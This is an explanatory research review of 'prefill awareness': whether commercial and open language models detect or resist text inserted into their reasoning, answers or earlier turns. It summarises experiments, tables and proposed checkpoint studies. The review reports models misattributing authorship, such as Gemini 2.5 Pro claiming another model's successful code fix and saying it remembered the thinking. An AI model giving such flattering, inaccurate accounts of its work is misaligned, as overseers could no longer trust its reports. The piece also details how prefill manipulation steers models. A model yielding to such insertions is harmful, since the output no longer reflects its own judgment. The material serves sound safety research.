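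Separate routes would help explain why two earlier findings seem to conflict. Models acting as judges tend to prefer text that is predictable to them, but the smaller Llama's answers about authorship were almost unrelated to predictability. G. and Lindsey propose that the judges' preference reflects implicit recognition and that the answers about authorship reflect explicit recognition. They leave open how a model determines that text is its own, but suspect that it combines several clues, including style, the Assistant's character and the model's stored intentions.

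### Why a narrower model may have more to compare

These experiments suggest how narrowing could help a model notice a prefill. A model that nearly always picks pizza has a definite expectation that haggis violates, while a model that would pick any of 50 foods has little basis for rejecting haggis. This is a hypothesis, since neither study varied how narrow a model was and measured the effect on its verdicts.

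A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an editor prefills half of all answers and picks one of 50 foods at random, so each has a probability of 0.02. A broad model that also picks at random can't learn anything from the topic, and the chance that an answer about haggis is a prefill stays at 50 per cent. A narrowed model picks pizza 90 per cent of the time and each of the other 49 foods about 0.2 per cent of the time. For that model, the chance becomes

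$$P(\text{prefill}\mid\text{haggis})=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.002}\approx 0.91$$

If the narrowed model called every answer about pizza its own and every other answer a prefill, it would correctly classify 90 per cent of its own answers and 98 per cent of the prefilled ones. But it would mistake a prefill about pizza for its own answer, so an editor who knew the model's most common topics could evade this method.

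The hypothesis predicts that narrowing matters most when a prefill is a reasonable answer that the model wouldn't have chosen. It should matter much less when the prefill is "bread" after a sentence about a clock, because even a broad model would give that reply a low probability. A given model should also detect prefills better on questions where its own answer is more predictable. Researchers could check this with a few hundred open questions, measuring for each how concentrated the model's topics are and how often it detects a prefill. Eight questions are too few, especially since short prefills reliably led to detection on only five.

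If the hypothesis is right, a model doesn't strictly need training on its own samples to recognize its own tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on other models' answers also narrows what a model writes, and even a base model has an earlier prediction that it could compare with an inserted word. Post-training might then narrow that prediction and teach the model to use it when a user asks about "your" answer.

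Reinforcement learning could strengthen both, but G. and Lindsey ran the verdict test only on the finished Llama model. Running it on the OLMo 3 checkpoints would show when the ability appears. Researchers could also use reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model to similar accuracy, with a method that keeps entropy high in one of them. If the lower-entropy copy detected more prefills on open questions but not more non sequiturs, that would support the hypothesis.

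## How often frontier models notice edited turns

The evidence that models compare an answer with an earlier plan comes from tests with 50 prompts on Claude and eight on Llama. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested recent commercial and open models on a much larger scale. The team, which includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, defines "prefill awareness" as a model's ability to distinguish its own past output from text that someone inserted or edited.

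### Questions without a right answer

A model may reject an inserted passage because it is false or harmful, regardless of who wrote it. To avoid this, the team used questions about everyday preferences, such as "Wildflower garden or a manicured lawn?". GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates. GPT-5 then rephrased each remaining question in seven ways. The team counted a question for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. A model choosing at random would do this for 1 question in 64, or about 24 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 did it for 652.

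The inserted text argued either for the model's usual choice or against it, and appeared in one of three places:

- In the reasoning condition, the model had to continue a passage of reasoning that leaned towards one option and stopped in mid-sentence.
- In the answer condition, it had to continue an answer of about 25 words that had already taken a side.
- In the earlier-turn condition, the conversation contained a complete answer, and the user then asked for one final choice.

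Commercial models generally don't let outsiders edit their hidden reasoning, so for these models the team put the reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of reasoning. This makes the reasoning condition somewhat artificial.

In the main experiment, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a particular option. The conversation didn't include that instruction, so the text was still off-policy in that context. The main results therefore don't depend on another model's style, although the instruction may have changed how the model wrote.

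### Detection and resistance

After the model continued, the team asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Detection means answering "not me" when there was an insertion. Resistance means the model's final position didn't follow the inserted text. When that text argued against the model's usual choice, resistance usually meant returning to that choice, but the team also counted hedged answers as resistance.

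Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on their position. It never flagged an unedited answer as inserted, so its balanced accuracy was 55 to 68 per cent (chance is 50). In the reasoning condition, it resisted 48.6 per cent of the time.

The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown for Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its preference:

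| Place of the inserted text | Detected and resisted | Detected only | Resisted only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

In the answer condition, Opus 4.5 usually followed text that it later said it hadn't written. In the earlier-turn condition, it often changed its answer but still said it had written the first one.

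Across the eight models in the main experiment, the three places and the two directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and the resistance rate was only 0.08. But this correlation compares averages, so detection and resistance can still be related in individual conversations. By the figures in the table, Opus 4.5 resisted in about 68 per cent of the reasoning cases that it detected and 38 per cent of those that it didn't. In the answer condition, the two rates were almost the same, at 20 and 18 per cent.

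The direction of influence in the reasoning condition is unclear. A model that recognizes foreign text may be more likely to reject it. But the model was asked about authorship only after it had continued, so a model that had already reversed its position could also take the contradiction as a sign of tampering.

Resistance to inserted text often looks like an ordinary change of mind. In one conversation the inserted text favoured colour-coded folders over text labels, and Opus 4.5 finished the sentence before writing "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". In another, the inserted text favoured the lawn over the wildflower garden. Opus 4.5 switched to the garden and criticized the inserted answer as its own, explaining that its first answer "leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

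Detection varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89 per cent of the opposing text in its reasoning and 66 per cent in its answers, with a false-alarm rate of at most 4 per cent. The larger Opus 4.5 detected considerably less. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also detected some insertions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never detected the inserted text, though they sometimes resisted it.

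### Style and preference

To separate the effects of style and preference, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its position or arguments. They then estimated how much the new wording and the direction of the argument each changed the odds of detection and resistance. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 4.73, for example, would raise a detection rate of 35 per cent to 72 per cent.

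| Model | Detection: another model's wording | Detection: opposing argument | Resistance: another model's wording | Resistance: opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

For the Claude models, style mattered most for detection and preference mattered most for resistance. An opposing argument affected Gemini 3 Flash's detection, but another model's wording did not. The factor of 1.60 for Opus 4.5 nearly disappeared in a second analysis that accounted for differences between questions.

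The large effect of preference on resistance follows partly from how resistance is defined. If the inserted text argues for the model's usual choice, the model can resist only by abandoning a choice it made seven times out of seven. The small effect of using another model's wording is more informative. If a model resisted because it recognized that it hadn't written the text, it should have resisted more when the text sounded less like its own.

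Another experiment added back the questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent. Resistance rose steeply with the consistency of the original preference, but detection hardly changed. The strength of the preference can therefore explain much of the resistance, even if the model doesn't recognize who wrote the text.

Even a very conspicuous style didn't always lead to detection. When the team rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, Opus 4.5 detected 93 per cent of them, Gemma 3 27B detected 33 per cent, and DeepSeek V3 detected none in 2,076 trials. Gemma detected 96 per cent when the insertions were in a babyish style of internet slang, so its near-zero score in the main test didn't mean it couldn't answer "not me". These styles may also have led some models to treat the conversation as role play, in which they might reasonably have written pirate talk themselves.

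### How the question changes the answer

The standard question asked for an immediate answer, and accuracy was much higher with other versions. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy for opposing text inserted in its reasoning was 72 per cent with the standard question, 86 per cent when the question explained how prefilling works and listed possible signs of it, and 96 per cent when the model could reason before answering. With the most effective questioning, it detected 95 per cent of these insertions, and its balanced accuracy for earlier turns rose from close to chance to between 69 and 72 per cent.

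If these questions had only made the model more likely to say "not me", it would also have said this about more of its own text, and balanced accuracy would have stayed about the same. The conversation must therefore contain evidence that the model doesn't use when it answers immediately. A model that reasons first can reread the conversation and look for oddities, as any other reader could, so this evidence needn't be a memory of what it intended to write.

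Asking only whether the model had written every word, without mentioning tampering, gave lower accuracy than the standard question in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection of opposing text by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the earlier-turn condition, it also raised the rate at which Opus 4.5 changed its mind about unedited answers from 1 to 12 per cent.

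When Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts, the clues it cited depended on where the text appeared. For text in the reasoning, 97 per cent of the explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning tag. For text in the answer, 77 per cent mentioned a style unlike its own, and 57 per cent mentioned experiences or preferences it doesn't have. In one case, it denied writing that it liked chewy sweets because it can't taste anything. For earlier turns, half the explanations cited a contradiction with what it wrote next.

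Like Llama's comments on style, these explanations may not give the real causes. Wang and colleagues print an example of an unedited answer, and it also contains the reasoning tag. If that is typical, the tag can't have distinguished edited answers from unedited ones.

### Who did the coding work

The team also tested longer transcripts of ordinary work. Six models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software faults. The team then showed each model its own transcripts and those of the other models, all presented as its own earlier turns, and asked whether it had written them. For the Claude models, the comparison left out transcripts by other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy for four versions of the question.

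| Model | Basic question | Detailed explanation | Reasoning first | No mention of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 55.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 51.2% |

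With only about 50 of each model's own transcripts, differences of a few points mean little, but some changes between columns are much larger. Opus 4.5 fell almost to chance on these transcripts when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning had helped on the preference questions. The subject of the conversation also matters, since GPT-5.2 scored 74 per cent on everyday chats with the basic question, while Opus 4.5 scored 52.

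The results are uneven partly because GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it succeeded than when it failed. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

A model that labels successful transcripts as its own more often than failed ones can appear to recognize its own work. Suppose it labels 90 per cent of successful transcripts and 30 per cent of failed ones as its own, regardless of which model wrote them. If it solves 80 per cent of the tasks and the other models solve 50 per cent, it will label 78 per cent of its own transcripts and 60 per cent of the other models' transcripts as its own. Its balanced accuracy is then 59 per cent, even though it has no ability to recognize its work. If it solved only 30 per cent of the tasks, the same tendency would give it a balanced accuracy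 of 44 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias, answering "not me" to nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. It can't have done this for every version of the question, because a balanced accuracy of 86.3 per cent requires claiming at least 73 per cent of its own work. Whether it claims a transcript evidently depends a great deal on how the question is asked.

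The testing software introduced another clue by accident. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added a hidden tag with an encoded message number to turns by GPT-5.2. The tag didn't appear in the software's transcript viewer, but the tested model received it as text. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Leaving the tags in changed its rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on everyday chats. On coding transcripts, the rate moved 8.5 points in the other direction, but with 47 transcripts in each group, that could easily be chance.

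### The same conversations for every model

The coding models produced different transcripts, so their scores are hard to compare. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from two public datasets. In most versions of each conversation, they replaced one assistant turn with a reply from another source. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that this turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns.

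Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one in 80 per cent of comparisons, Opus 4.5 in 75 per cent, GPT-5.2 in 66 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59 per cent. GPT-4o did so in 43 per cent and GPT-4.1 Mini in 34 per cent, so these two tended to rate the originals as more suspicious. In one conversation about crime near an address, a formal list of resources appeared after a series of short, casual replies. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn 85, and GPT-4o mini rated it 10.

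This test measures whether a model notices a change of writer, which isn't the same as recognizing its own text. The tested model hadn't written the surrounding assistant turns, so it could succeed by comparing the styles of two other writers. The results differed little across the six models that wrote the replacements.

The models that best detected replacements scored worst at locating them, perhaps only because they marked the most suspicious sentence and stopped. When asked which sentences were foreign, Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.55. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, every sentence of the replaced turn was foreign, so a model that correctly marked one sentence out of 13 would score 0.14, and a model that marked them all would score 1. The test doesn't show whether a model could find a few foreign words inside its own answer.

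When the team asked models to continue the conversations without asking about tampering, fewer than 1 per cent of any model's replies mentioned it, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one emotional conversation, the team replaced a turn with an unrelated reply about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the replacement a rating of 100 when asked, but otherwise continued the original conversation without mentioning it. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and other members of the same team, also described the ability in March 2026 as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

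### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the leading models released since. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a minor increase in susceptibility to prefills compared with Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility is closer to failing to resist inserted text than to failing to detect it, because a model can follow text that it would disown if asked.

Li and colleagues tested 25 open models in October 2026, including newer ones, but they varied the role of the message and not its writer. Among the 16 models with published scores on a difficult science test, the scores had almost no relation to whether a model distinguished or recognized messages in its own role, so greater general ability doesn't necessarily bring better recognition.

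The same study included a game in which models were never asked who wrote a message. The writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number, so the model should wait for a guess if it had written the message and make a guess if the user had. Editing the internal directions that mark the assistant's messages changed how some models played, as well as what they said about authorship. So when the chat header identifies the author, one internal signal can affect both what a model reports and how it acts.

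### Why these comparisons can't isolate reinforcement learning

The Claude models did best on several of these tests, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Commercial models also differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and intended character. For example, Opus 4.5 often disowned text because it contained claims of human experiences, and a model could learn to do this from supervised examples of how an assistant should describe itself. Developers publish few details about these differences and usually don't release intermediate checkpoints.

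Which models researchers can test also depends on what companies allow. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* explains that developers usually can't write the start of a commercial chat model's response. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a half-finished sentence. Eight models also had enough stable preferences for the main experiment, and none came from OpenAI.

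Each of those eight models also had its own set of questions. The filter for stable preferences complicates the study of reinforcement learning, which can narrow a model's choices. A model that picks its favourite option 80 per cent of the time will pick it seven times in a row on 21 per cent of questions, while one that picks it 95 per cent of the time will do so on 70 per cent. Narrowing could therefore give a model more usable questions and more resistance, even if it recognized inserted text no better than before.

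A fair test would compare checkpoints of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. It would use the same inserted passages for both, and only questions on which both had equally strong preferences. It would also need to include unedited answers from each checkpoint, to show whether the model had become better at detecting edits or just more likely to deny writing any answer.
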